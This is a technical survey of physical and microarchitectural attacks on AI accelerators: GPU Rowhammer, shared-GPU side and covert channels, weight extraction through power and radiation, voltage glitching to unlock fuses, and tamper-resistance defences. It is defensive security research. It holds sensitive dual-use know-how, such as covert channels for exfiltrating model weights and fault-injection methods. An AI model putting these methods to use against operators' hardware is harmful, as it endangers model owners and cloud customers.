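| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | ECC | Most serious result |
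|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Off | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | Off | Control of the host if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Off | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Off | Access to all host memory if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Off; also on for the A6000 | Control of the host, even with ECC and the IOMMU on |

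News reports disagreed about what GPUThor can do when ECC is on. The paper answers this clearly, but only for the A6000, which the researchers owned and could run with ECC on. They rented the other three cards, and the provider did not give them the option to turn ECC on.

ECC on the A6000 adds one byte of check data to every 16 bytes. This lets the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one, in which case the hardware "corrects" a fourth bit that was fine and reports that all is well. Across four banks, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it failed to notice. They could use these errors in three ways:

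- **Crashing the GPU.** A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The attack caused about one an hour. If each repair took 18 minutes, an average that earlier research found for GPUs in the cloud, the card would be out of use for about five and a half hours a day.
- **Taking over the host with a detected error.** The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error, and the attack needs less than one. It works only if the IOMMU is off, and 26 of the 94 errors were suitable.
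- **Taking over the host with the unnoticed error.** Nothing crashes, so the attacker has as much time as they need, and the attack works with the IOMMU on.

ECC made the attack much slower. Finding usable flips without triggering the card's repair system took about four days, although the final stage took less than two minutes. The most powerful version depends on one triple flip found on one card. The A5000 may be more vulnerable, since it had two triple flips with ECC off, but nobody has tested it with ECC on.

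The experiments also revealed a way to cheat NVIDIA, which replaces cards under its returns policy if they have too many uncorrectable errors in one bank. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours, so a dishonest owner could use up a card's spare rows on purpose and ask for a new card.

### Are data-centre chips safe?

Every data-centre GPU tested in these studies withstood the attacks. GPUHammer found no bit flips on the A100, which uses HBM2e. GPUThor found none on the A30, which uses HBM2, or on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards with GDDR6. Memory type alone therefore cannot explain the results. The researchers suggest that these cards may have different built-in defences.

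Lin and colleagues also found no bit flips when they tried GPUThor on newer cards, namely Ada-generation workstation cards and the RTX 4090, a gaming card with GDDR6X memory.

These results are encouraging but only weak evidence that the chips are immune. On the A6000, better attack methods raised the number of flips per gigabyte from 16 to more than 114,000 in about a year. HBM is also vulnerable in principle. Laboratory tests with special equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, not many more than the A6000 needs. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that the Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected.

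HBM3 and GDDR7 memory chips have built-in error correction. It repairs single bit flips before anyone can see them, so a test that finds no flips may mean that none occurred or that the chip corrected them all. Several flips in the same block could still go uncorrected, and researchers have defeated a similar protection in DDR5 memory.

Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also limit the damage from a detected error to the program that caused it, making it harder for an attacker to crash other customers' work. This would not help against an error that the hardware does not detect.

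### What leaks between programs that share a GPU

Data-centre GPUs are less well protected against attacks that leave memory intact and exploit response times. If two programs share a circuit, each can tell from delays when the other is keeping it busy. This can create a side channel, which leaks information about one program to the other, or, if the programs cooperate, a covert channel, through which they communicate even though the system is supposed to keep them apart.

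*Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) examines the circuit that handles almost every memory access on NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100. This circuit serves a fast memory divided into 32 banks. If the threads of one program need different data from the same bank, the circuit fetches the items one at a time, and each extra item adds exactly two clock cycles on the A100 and H100. In the worst case, when all 32 threads are waiting for the same bank, a read takes 62 cycles longer than one with no conflict.

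The researchers ran separate programs under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs use a GPU at once. One program signalled to another by keeping the circuit busy or leaving it idle. The channel carried 20 megabits a second on the V100 and 44 on the H100. Sending 16 gigabytes of model weights at the higher rate would take about 50 minutes. The sender would already need access to the weights, so the channel would suit malicious code that has got into a company's software but has no network connection of its own.

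They also found that the circuit favours programs that started earlier, so when it is full, a program that keeps asking for data can hold up one that started later. A single group of 32 threads slowed another program's matrix multiplication by up to 563 times on the H100 and 750 times on the A100. A customer would notice such a slowdown but might not be able to tell what caused it.

Han and Talbot used the same delays to recover a complete encryption key. The encryption program looked up values in a table at positions that depended on the key. For each possible value of part of the key, the researchers predicted the number of conflicts and compared the prediction with the actual running time. They timed the encryption program directly and did not show that one cloud customer could steal another's key this way.

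Information can also leak between GPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) describes side channels and covert channels on the links that connect NVIDIA GPUs, so giving each customer a separate GPU may not be enough to prevent leaks if the GPUs remain connected.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets cloud companies divide some data-centre GPUs into partitions, giving each customer a separate share of the memory. It isolates customers more strongly than MPS, but it does not separate everything. In 2023, researchers showed that information could cross between partitions through the TLBs, small caches of recent page-table entries.

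Programs sometimes leave data in memory when they finish using it. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that an attacker could read a language model's answers from uncleared GPU memory. The remedy is to overwrite memory before another program gets it, as the H100 does in confidential mode. This takes time and does not prevent leaks while both programs are running.

### Tricking the accelerator itself

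In a confused-deputy attack, a program gets a trusted component (the deputy) to carry out a request using permissions the program itself lacks. A program that can use the accelerator this way may not need to flip bits or measure time.

A phone app might be allowed to use the phone's AI accelerator but not to read another app's messages. The accelerator can access memory directly, often including memory the app can't. If the app gives it the address of the messages and nothing checks whether the app may read them, the accelerator could fetch them. In May 2026, researchers reported that they had examined seven accelerators for phones and other devices and could make six of them act beyond an application's permissions.

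The defence is to check every request against the permissions of the app that made it, not those of the accelerator. An IOMMU can do this if the driver sets it up separately for each app, though this adds work to memory accesses and depends on the driver being correct. The result for phone chips does not show that data-centre accelerators have the same flaw. But GPUBreach exploited a related mistake in NVIDIA's driver, which used its privileges on the host to act on data that an attacker had changed.

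### What the defences cost

ECC is the easiest defence against Rowhammer to adopt, because owners of many workstation cards only have to turn it on. On the A6000, it uses about 6% of the memory, reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. Some operators evidently consider this overhead too high, since Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Stronger codes could repair several flips at once, but they would use more memory and bandwidth.

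Turning on the IOMMU also helps, because it stops GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host. NVIDIA can release a software update to fix the driver bugs that GPUBreach used. Neither step prevents the bit flips, so an attacker could still take over the GPU's memory.

The driver could also keep page tables well away from memory that ordinary programs control. This is difficult because rows next to each other on the chip can have addresses that are far apart. Hu and colleagues found bit flips up to 15 rows away by address. Placing data at random would force attackers to find the weak cells again each time, but it may slow the GPU down.

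Partitions and confidential mode keep different customers' data out of the same memory bank. This blocks the kind of attack GPUHammer used to damage another user's model. Researchers have not yet established whether other Rowhammer attacks are possible in these modes.

Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which is a warning sign of an attack. NVIDIA's standard tools report the error count, but it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the GPU counts an undetected triple bit flip as a successful correction.

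BARE-AI, a proposed monitor built into the accelerator, checks for the effects on the model instead. It records statistics about each layer's output, such as how many values are zero, and a small detector compares them with the model's normal behaviour. Rahaman and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98% for image models and between 74% and 95% for language models. The monitor can also reset suspicious weights, which restored image models almost completely but language models only in part.

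The monitor would add less than 4% to the chip's area and less than 3% to its energy use, and answers would take about 10% longer. Its overhead, unlike that of ECC, doesn't depend on how many bits an attacker flips. These figures come from a simulated circuit, and the designers intended the monitor for small devices such as those in vehicles. A monitor of this kind would also miss an attacker who took over the host by changing a page table and didn't alter the model.

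Future memory could prevent the flips by counting how often each row is activated and refreshing its neighbours in time. Industry standards for some types of memory already include such methods, but their overhead on GPUs is unknown. They may also create new leaks. *Not so refreshing* (Nazaraliyev et al., 2025) describes an attack on GPUs that exploits one of these Rowhammer defences.

The most reliable way to protect customers from each other is to give each one a separate GPU, but a customer who needs only a quarter of a GPU then has to pay for all of it. Separate GPUs also don't protect the host, because GPUBreach works even if the attacker is the only user. An operator who runs untrusted programs directly on a server with a vulnerable card therefore still needs the other defences or a different card.

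## What can an attacker do with the chip in hand?

An attacker who has an accelerator can measure its power use and electromagnetic emissions, disturb its supply voltage, or open its package. Researchers have used power and emission measurements to recover model weights from small accelerators, but not from a data-centre chip. In November 2026, a researcher used voltage disturbances to undo factory limits on the GA100, the die in NVIDIA's A100 data-centre chip.

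### Why radiation depends on the numbers

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage, and changing a bit moves a small electric charge. The more bits change at once, the more power the chip draws and the more it radiates.

Suppose a register holds zero, and the chip adds to it the product of a secret weight and an input the attacker knows. If the weight is 5, inputs of 1 and 3 give 5 and 15, or 101 and 1111 in binary, so two bits change for the first input and four for the second. If the weight is 6, the results are 6 and 18, or 110 and 10010, so two bits change for each input. An attacker who measures more radiation for the input 3 than for the input 1, a sign that more bits changed, can rule out a weight of 6.

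Measurements are so noisy that the attacker needs recordings for a great many inputs. For each possible value of a weight, a computer predicts how many bits should change with each input, and the value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one. This is practical because the chip adds up a neuron's inputs in steps, and each intermediate sum depends on only one or a few unknown weights, so the attacker can find them a few at a time. Researchers first used side channels of this kind in the 1990s to extract keys from smart cards.

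### Weights and structure from small accelerators

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heat sink and placed a probe beside the power supply's capacitors. On the older module, they recorded the probe's signal for ten days and then needed about six minutes of computing per weight. The attacker must already know the model's structure and inputs and have an identical module to practise on.

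The researchers extracted only the first layers of the image model, which has millions of weights. At six minutes per weight, a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years, although many computers could share the work. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which does little to help developers whose models run in products anyone can buy.

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, but large models run mostly on tensor cores, which are specialized units for matrix multiplication. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tensor cores. A tensor core multiplies the same weight by many inputs at once, so the researchers predicted the energy use of a group of 32 threads instead of a single thread. This let them use some of the activity that had been noise in the earlier attack. The attack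 took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, but BarraCUDA had already averaged about 300,000 on the same module, so the main advance was reaching the tensor cores. The researchers also had to set three of every four inputs to zero. An attacker cannot do this with a language model, because the model first turns words into fixed lists of numbers.

Other attacks recover a model's structure, meaning the type, size and order of its layers. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) did this in *TPUXtract* on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for devices outside data centres. They ran possible versions of the first layer on the device, kept the one whose electromagnetic radiation best matched the victim model's, then moved on to the next layer. The method works even on a model the attacker has never seen. The attacker must be able to run other models on the device but does not need to see the victim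 model's outputs. The researchers told Google about the weakness, according to NC State.

A thief who knows only a model's structure still has to train a model, but the BarraCUDA attack requires knowing the structure in advance. Users' data on the Edge TPU may also be at risk. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an attack that aims to recover the chip's inputs, which on such devices can include medical images.

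| Attack | Chip | What it recovered | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | 9,564 weights and other parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million recordings with a probe on the board |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from one layer | Up to 3 million recordings with a probe on the board |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights of one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, with a probe on the chip |
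| Kraken, from a distance | RTX 4090 | Clues to single weights | 2 million recordings from a metre away |
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Layer structure, with 99.91% accuracy | A probe on the chip |
| Energon | NVIDIA A40 | Differences between models' structures | Two minutes of power readings |

### How much of this works on a data-centre chip?

*Energon* (2025) found that language models of different sizes produced visibly different patterns of power use on the A40, a data-centre GPU. The patterns depended on the number of layers and the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate words to each other. An observer could use these patterns to guess which model a company is running, but the power readings did not reveal any weights.

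Kraken's experiment with the RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, is the closest anyone has come to reading a language model's weights on a large GPU. Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna a metre from the card, behind glass. They assumed that an attacker already knew seven of the eight weights used to compute each result, and searched for the last among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They say this proves that the signal exists, but that exploiting it is not yet practical.

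Large chips are harder to attack because a probe picks up the mixed signals of many units working on different numbers at once. The Jetson Orin Nano has eight streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain a GPU's arithmetic units, and the A100 has 108. BarraCUDA predicts that an attacker could use several probes at once, at a higher cost. The attacker would also have to remove the heat sink and keep the chip cool without it.

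The number of values to extract is a bigger obstacle. Lee and colleagues note that an encryption key has 128 or 256 bits, whereas a model's weights take up far more memory. At five minutes per weight, BarraCUDA's rate on the newer Jetson, extracting a model with 200 billion weights would take one computer about 1.9 million years, and 100,000 computers about 19 years. But an attacker might not need all the weights. Companies often adapt a published model by training a small set of extra weights, and an attacker who already has that model needs only the extra ones.

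Stealing a model by measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation is a more serious threat to devices that attackers can buy and take apart than to chips in a data centre. In a data centre, there are usually easier ways to steal the model, such as copying the weights through the host in normal mode or using an interposer on the host's memory in confidential mode. Designers can make the radiation attack harder by shuffling the order of the multiplications or mixing random numbers into them, but both methods slow the chip down.

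### Making a chip err on purpose

In fault injection, an attacker deliberately causes errors in a chip's operation instead of only measuring it. A circuit needs enough voltage to finish each step before the next tick of the clock. If the voltage drops briefly, a signal may arrive late, and the chip may store a wrong value or skip an instruction. Attackers can also disturb the clock, or use electromagnetic pulses and lasers, which are more precise but need more elaborate equipment.

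The effect of a fault depends on where in the chip it occurs. Faults in the arithmetic units corrupt the model's answers. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, disturbing 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced a model's accuracy. Faults in a control processor can defeat the chip's protections. For example, if the boot ROM code detects a bad firmware signature but a fault makes the processor skip the instruction to stop, the forged firmware runs even though the cryptography worked correctly. Such an attack may succeed only once in many attempts, but someone who owns the chip can restart it and try again as often as they like.

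*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a 2016 chip that combines CPUs with a small GPU. Tesla used the chip for driver assistance, and Mercedes-Benz used it for dashboard displays. Hackers had already attacked its predecessor, the chip in the Nintendo Switch, by disturbing its voltage, and the researchers wanted to know whether NVIDIA had fixed the problem.

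NVIDIA's Tegra X2 contained a hidden bootloader that the company used for testing and disabled with fuses before selling the chip. Researchers made the chip run this bootloader anyway by causing a voltage fault during start-up. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges, and they copied the boot ROM and the keys that decrypt later stages of the firmware. The equipment was cheap and easy to get. The fuses remained blown, so an attacker would have to repeat the fault at every start, perhaps with a small circuit hidden in the device.

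NVIDIA reproduced the attack and confirmed that it affected the X2 and earlier chips. It said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. Firmware updates could not easily protect the chips already sold.

Server CPUs have had the same problem. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that researchers at the same university, TU Berlin, used voltage faults in 2021 to extract keys from the security processor in AMD's EPYC chips. When researchers extended the technique to a newer desktop processor in 2025, AMD replied that such attacks were outside its threat model.

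### The A100's die and its fuses

In 2021, NVIDIA introduced the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency. It uses the same GA100 die as the A100, but NVIDIA enabled only 70 of the die's 128 streaming multiprocessors and 8 or 10 gigabytes of the card's high-bandwidth memory. The rest of the memory is still in the package.

Owners first recovered some of the locked memory with software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* describes a free program that increased the card's usable memory from 8 gigabytes to as much as 64. The program builds on a June 2026 paper by Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, who had defeated a protection in the firmware of the GPU's security processor.

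In November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate went further and changed the fuses themselves, which the chip normally prevents owners from writing. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, Kate briefly disturbed the supply voltage during start-up, which made the fuse controller accept writes. Kate then blew more fuses to switch disabled parts of the chip back on. An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, designed the circuit board that disturbed the voltage, and its main component costs $8.

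Nine of Kate's ten cards then had 80 gigabytes of working memory and the tenth had 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*. The unlocked cards had 120 to 126 working multiprocessors, more than the 108 in an A100 as sold, because NVIDIA disables some in every A100 to allow for manufacturing defects. In one benchmark, an unlocked card was about 18% faster than an A100.

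That benchmark did not use the tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI. Kate had also not tested error correction, the video engines or the feature that divides a GPU between customers. NVLink still needed further board repairs. TechRadar's list of gaps is more specific and seems more reliable than Tom's Hardware's claim that the best card works with its "full feature set". Each card took between one and 48 hours to unlock, and a mistake with a fuse is permanent.

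### Which way should a fuse work?

Kate argues that blowing a fuse should only take features away. Suppose a block of memory is on if its fuse is intact and off if the fuse is blown. The factory blows the fuse to make the cheaper product. An attacker who later becomes able to write fuses can only switch off more memory, because nobody can restore a blown fuse. If some fuses can instead override earlier restrictions, the same attacker can turn the cheaper product into the expensive one. On the GA100, blowing more fuses could relax restrictions.

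NVIDIA has not said publicly why it built the chip this way. It may have wanted flexibility, since an override lets a factory correct a mistake or move a chip to a different product late in production. With a strictly one-way design, a chip with a wrongly blown fuse has to be sold in the cheaper category or thrown away.

The attacker induced a fault that made the Tegra X2 act as if a blown fuse were intact. One-way fuses would not have prevented this, because the attacker did not write any fuses. A designer therefore also has to protect the chip while it reads its fuses and acts on them, for example with sensors that detect an unusual voltage.

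### Speed limits on consumer cards

In October 2026, owners of NVIDIA's GeForce gaming cards began to remove a different kind of limit, which halves the speed of a type of matrix multiplication common in AI. NVIDIA sets this limit in registers that the driver cannot change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* explains that firmware for SEC2, the security processor, contained the flaw from Pry's paper. Modders used the flaw to run their own code on SEC2 and lift the limit. Secure boot did not stop them because NVIDIA had signed the flawed firmware.

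The change doubled the RTX 4090's peak rate from about 166 to 332 trillion operations a second. Real programs gained less. One owner measured improvements of 12% to 34% in matrix multiplication, and chatbots wrote at about the same speed as before, because their speed depends on how fast the card can read its memory.

Unlike a blown fuse, this unlock disappears when the power goes off. A tool released in November reapplies it from a USB stick at every start, before the operating system loads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows*. NVIDIA can release corrected firmware, but owners who want the extra speed have no reason to install it, and the old version will keep working unless the chip itself can be made to reject it.

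### Limits that the owner wants to remove

A chip's owner is hard to keep out because they can work for months unnoticed and buy spare chips to practise on. Attestation doesn't stop them either, because owners who run their own models on their own cards don't have to prove anything to a remote customer.

The reward for breaking a limit can also grow long after the chip leaves the factory. The CMP 170HX, a mining card, cost $4,300 new and later sold for about $250 second-hand. A shortage of HBM then made its hidden memory valuable, and by November 2026 the cards cost $2,500 to $3,000. An 80-gigabyte A100 cost up to $20,000, so a lock that was good enough for a mining card in 2021 was now protecting something worth several times the card's price.

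An attack spreads further when owners can use it without special skills. Anyone can download the software unlocks, so a single flaw in signed firmware affected three generations of consumer cards within weeks. Kate's method requires soldering and up to two days of work per card. A hobbyist may find that worthwhile, but it would be slow for a data centre's worth of cards. A government that wanted to limit exported chips in this way would have to plan for buyers with more money and staff than a hobbyist.

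The surest way to withhold a feature is to leave out the hardware for it. This is expensive because the maker has to design and manufacture a separate chip. Fuses avoid that expense and also let makers sell partly defective chips. Leaving parts out may not be enough if they belong outside the chip's package. NVIDIA omitted 12 capacitors from the mining card's circuit board, which leaves it with a quarter of the usual PCIe connections, but an owner might be able to solder the capacitors on.

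These cases are limited evidence about NVIDIA's newer data-centre chips. Kate worked on the GA100, which is two generations older than Blackwell, and the developer of one of the consumer unlocks says the method does not cover Hopper or Blackwell. NVIDIA's promise of countermeasures in 2021 covered Tegra chips, not data-centre GPUs. The lack of a published attack on the H100 is not strong evidence of safety, because few independent researchers would risk ruining such an expensive card. Interest may grow as used H100s become cheaper.

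A similar flaw in the H100 could do more harm. Modders used SEC2 on the consumer cards to change a speed setting, but on the H100 it also has access to customers' data and, according to Gu and colleagues, to the chip's secret key. An attacker who could run code on SEC2 might be able to impersonate the chip or read a customer's data, though nobody has shown this.

### Looking through the back of the chip

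An attacker can also use near-infrared light, which passes through silicon. Manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, with the transistors against the package and plain silicon on top. After removing the lid and thinning the silicon, the attacker can watch transistors switch or use a laser to cause faults. Traditional metal shields do not help because they cover the front of the chip.

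AMD published two security bulletins in 2026 about attacks of this kind on its 7-series FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can configure after buying them. TechRadar's article on AMD's tamper-resistant chips summarises both. In February, AMD reported that researchers had probed an error-checking circuit and reconstructed complete circuit designs that customers had loaded. In September, it reported that a researcher had used light to recover part of an encrypted configuration file in readable form. AMD placed both attacks outside the threat model for these chips. For high-risk uses, it suggested protective coatings or tamper-responsive enclosures.

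These attacks worked on an older, simpler kind of chip, and it is unclear how well they would work on an accelerator. Near-infrared light has a wavelength of about a thousand nanometres, so on a modern chip one spot covers many transistors and their signals blend together. The chip also has to run while the attacker watches it, with its back uncovered and no heat sink in the way. But an attacker who wants a key has much less to extract than one who wants a whole model.

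Keys in fuses stay on the chip without power, so the attacker does not have to keep it running. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) explains that anyone with an optical microscope can read the oldest type of fuse, which factories cut with a laser. The security firm IOActive (2025) showed that attackers can also extract the contents of antifuses, which store a bit by breaking down a thin layer of insulation and which vendors had described as highly secure for years. The chips in that study used a 40-nanometre process, whereas the GA100 is a 7-nanometre die, so the result may not carry over directly.

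### Why HBM is hard to probe

Weights in HBM are harder to reach than keys in fuses because they disappear soon after the power goes off. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who strip a chip layer by layer and photograph each layer to reconstruct the design. This destroys the chip, so it cannot recover data that exists only while the memory is running. To read the weights, an attacker would have to open the package, keep the GPU and its memory working, and tap the connections between them.

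HBM has no socket where an interposer could fit. Each stack exchanges data with the processor through a thousand or more fine wires, and the GA100 package has six stacks. An attacker who managed to tap a few wires would see only a small fraction of the traffic and would still have to work out which parts of the model it came from. On an H100, though, they could read that fraction directly, because the chip does not encrypt its HBM.

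## How can a chip detect and resist physical tampering?

Sensors built into a chip can detect a disturbed voltage, a stopped clock or an opened package and trigger the chip to erase its keys. Designers can also seal the hardware in an enclosure that erases the keys when someone drills into it. Such enclosures have protected small security computers for decades, but a data-centre accelerator gives off far more heat, and losing one to a false alarm costs far more.

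### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

Tamper resistance makes an attack slower or more destructive. For example, a maker can cover a circuit board in hard resin, so that scraping it off is likely to break the components underneath. Tamper evidence leaves a mark for someone to find later, such as a torn seal on a server's lid. Tamper detection raises an alarm during the attack, for example when a switch under the lid opens. Tamper response is what the device does next, usually erasing its keys.

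Tamper-evident seals help only if someone checks them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. An inspection may find an interposer left in a server, but it comes too late if a thief has already copied the weights. Preventing that theft requires detecting the tampering and responding quickly.

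### Measures on the chip

| Measure | What it is meant to stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage sensor | Brief drops that make the chip skip an instruction | The drop may be faster than the response |
| Clock sensor | Stopping the clock to read stored values, or disturbing it to cause errors | Cold can slow the sensor |
| Light sensor | Opening the package | An attacker may work in darkness or at a wavelength it misses |
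| Temperature sensor | Cooling the chip to preserve data or upset other sensors | It must tolerate the coldest place where customers use the chip |
| Duplicated control logic | A fault in one copy of a circuit | One disturbance may affect both copies |
| Masking | Learning a secret from power use or radiation | An attacker who freezes the chip can read all the parts of the secret |

Duplicated logic helps against voltage faults that make a boot ROM skip a signature check. Two copies of the control processor run the same code, and the chip continues only if both accept the signature. A single voltage drop reaches both copies at once, so designers can run the second copy a few clock cycles behind the first to make the drop hit them at different points in the code. If a fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making one copy accept a forgery, the chance of both accepting it is one in a million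 only when faults in the two copies are independent.

Glitch detectors respond to disturbances of the voltage or clock, so they may not help against a laser aimed at a few transistors. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that has these detectors. The researchers fired laser pulses at two nearby positions to turn a permanently disabled debugging feature back on, then recovered a secret from one-time-programmable memory. They had to damage the chip's packaging and use about $250,000 of laboratory equipment, far more than the voltage attack on NVIDIA's mining card needed.

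Masking splits a secret into random parts. To store a key bit *k*, the chip picks a random bit *a* and stores *a* and *b* separately, where:

b = k XOR a

The chip can store each key bit as two bits, which differ if the key bit is 1 (0 and 1, or 1 and 0) and match if it is 0 (0 and 0, or 1 and 1). It chooses between the two possible pairs at random, so each stored bit is 1 half the time whatever the key bit is, and measuring only one of them reveals nothing about the key. The chip also does its calculations on the two bits separately and keeps choosing new random bits. An attacker has to combine noisy measurements of both bits, which usually takes many more recordings.

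A chip can also avoid storing its key permanently. When a memory cell inside a processor powers on, tiny differences between its transistors push it towards 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way each time. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that uses such irregularities. It corrects the few cells that have changed since the last start and computes a key from the rest.

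While the chip is off, it stores no key that someone could find with a microscope, as they could if the key were in a fuse. But the key has to pass through wires and registers when the chip uses it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker could read it there with a fine probe or a laser.

### Freezing a chip before it erases its key

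Erasing a key protects it only if the chip finishes before an attacker interrupts the erasure. *Chypnosis* (Tajik et al., 2025) showed that a very fast voltage drop can leave a chip unable to switch its transistors but still able to hold data. The clock stops, and the attacker has as long as they need to read the registers.

In *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, AMD acknowledges that the built-in voltage monitor on the tested chips was too slow. AMD believes two families of its configurable chips are affected, and in December 2025 it was still investigating twelve others, including Versal. AMD suggests adding a clock monitor with an asynchronous reset, which clears the data without waiting for the next clock tick.

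Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Chypothermia*, found a way around this defence. They put a reduced version of the OpenTitan root of trust on a configurable AMD chip. Its encryption engine used masking, an alarm erased the keys if the temperature fell below −40°C, and a clock sensor could reset the key registers without waiting for a clock tick. At room temperature, the sensor detected a sudden voltage drop and the chip wiped its key. At −36°C, the sensor did not detect the same drop and the key stayed in the registers.

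The clock sensor sends the clock signal through a chain of small circuits. On many modern chips, cold slows those circuits, which gives the attacker more time before the alarm. Masking doesn't help here because both parts of the secret stay in place while the chip is frozen.

The researchers also cooled three types of chip with liquid nitrogen. Their clock circuits failed at about −100°C, −150°C and −176°C, but the evidence indicated that the chips kept their data. On one chip, the temperature and voltage sensor returned impossible readings even after the chip warmed up, yet the high-temperature alarm never went off.

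Dana and colleagues explain that designers can't just set the temperature alarm higher, because equipment in the Arctic may reach −40°C in normal use. An alarm at 0°C would rarely cause trouble for an accelerator that stays in a heated building, but the chip would still need protection during transport and while it is switched off. The researchers' remedy is to surround the clock sensor with 1,500 small circuits that generate heat and keep it at its normal temperature.

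The combined attack required removing about 99% of the capacitance that steadied the chip's main supply voltage and connecting an external power source. The experiments do not show that the attack would work on an accelerator, which has a much larger power supply.

### AMD's Versal TR

In November 2026, AMD announced three tamper-resistant Versal TR chips, which include protection for the back of the silicon. They combine CPUs, programmable circuits and AI arithmetic units, and are mainly intended for equipment such as defence systems and industrial controls. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of the H100's rate.

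AMD bonds a second die full of sensors to the back of the main one, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The sensor die covers the side through which researchers used infrared light to read AMD's older configurable chips. If someone damages or removes it, the chip will not start. AMD mentions "cryptographic binding" between the two dies without explaining it, but TechRadar suggests that it pairs them so that an attacker cannot fit a substitute. A new glitch detector can also catch disturbances on two supply voltages at once.

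The announcement does not explain what happens if the sensors detect an attack on a chip that is already running. Blocking the next start would protect a key that the chip unlocks during start-up, but protecting data already in its registers would require a faster response.

AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified physical attacks. The product page does not link to the documents that list those attacks. Independent laboratories will have to wait to test the chip, since AMD expects the first samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

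The French research institute CEA-Leti presented a shield for the back of a chip in 2017, but such shields have been expensive and usually custom-made. AMD is offering one in a standard product, and customers can start their designs on an ordinary version of the chip and switch to the shielded one later.

The protection would be harder to add to a large accelerator because most of its heat leaves through the back of the die. AMD's threat model for its EPYC server processors still excludes physical attacks.

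### Sealed enclosures and FIPS 140

An enclosure can protect the circuit board and memory as well as the chip. Its walls often contain a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth so that a drill is likely to hit it. A circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance and erases the keys if the reading changes. A battery keeps this circuit running when the device is unplugged, because otherwise an attacker could cut the power before drilling.

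FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys, has four levels. For physical security, they require roughly the following:

- **Level 1:** ordinary production-quality components.
- **Level 2:** tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage.
- **Level 3:** a strong enclosure, with erasure of the keys if someone opens a cover or door.
- **Level 4:** detection of attempts to break in from any direction, with immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

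In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at Level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, but were unsure how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state, partly because their makers publish little about the defences. The software inside the enclosure must also be secure. Researchers extracted keys from an older IBM device, the 4758, by exploiting its software without breaching the enclosure.

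Some enclosures work without a battery. The device derives its key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's mesh. Drilling through the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer derive the key. Deriving the key may take seconds, though, while an alarm circuit can respond in about a millisecond, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two.

Radio waves may be easier to use in something as large as a server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that sends radio waves through an enclosure and measures how they reflect. In an ideal enclosure, the system detected needles less than a millimetre thick inserted by a robot. In a ten-day test, it also detected probing attacks on a running 19-inch server.

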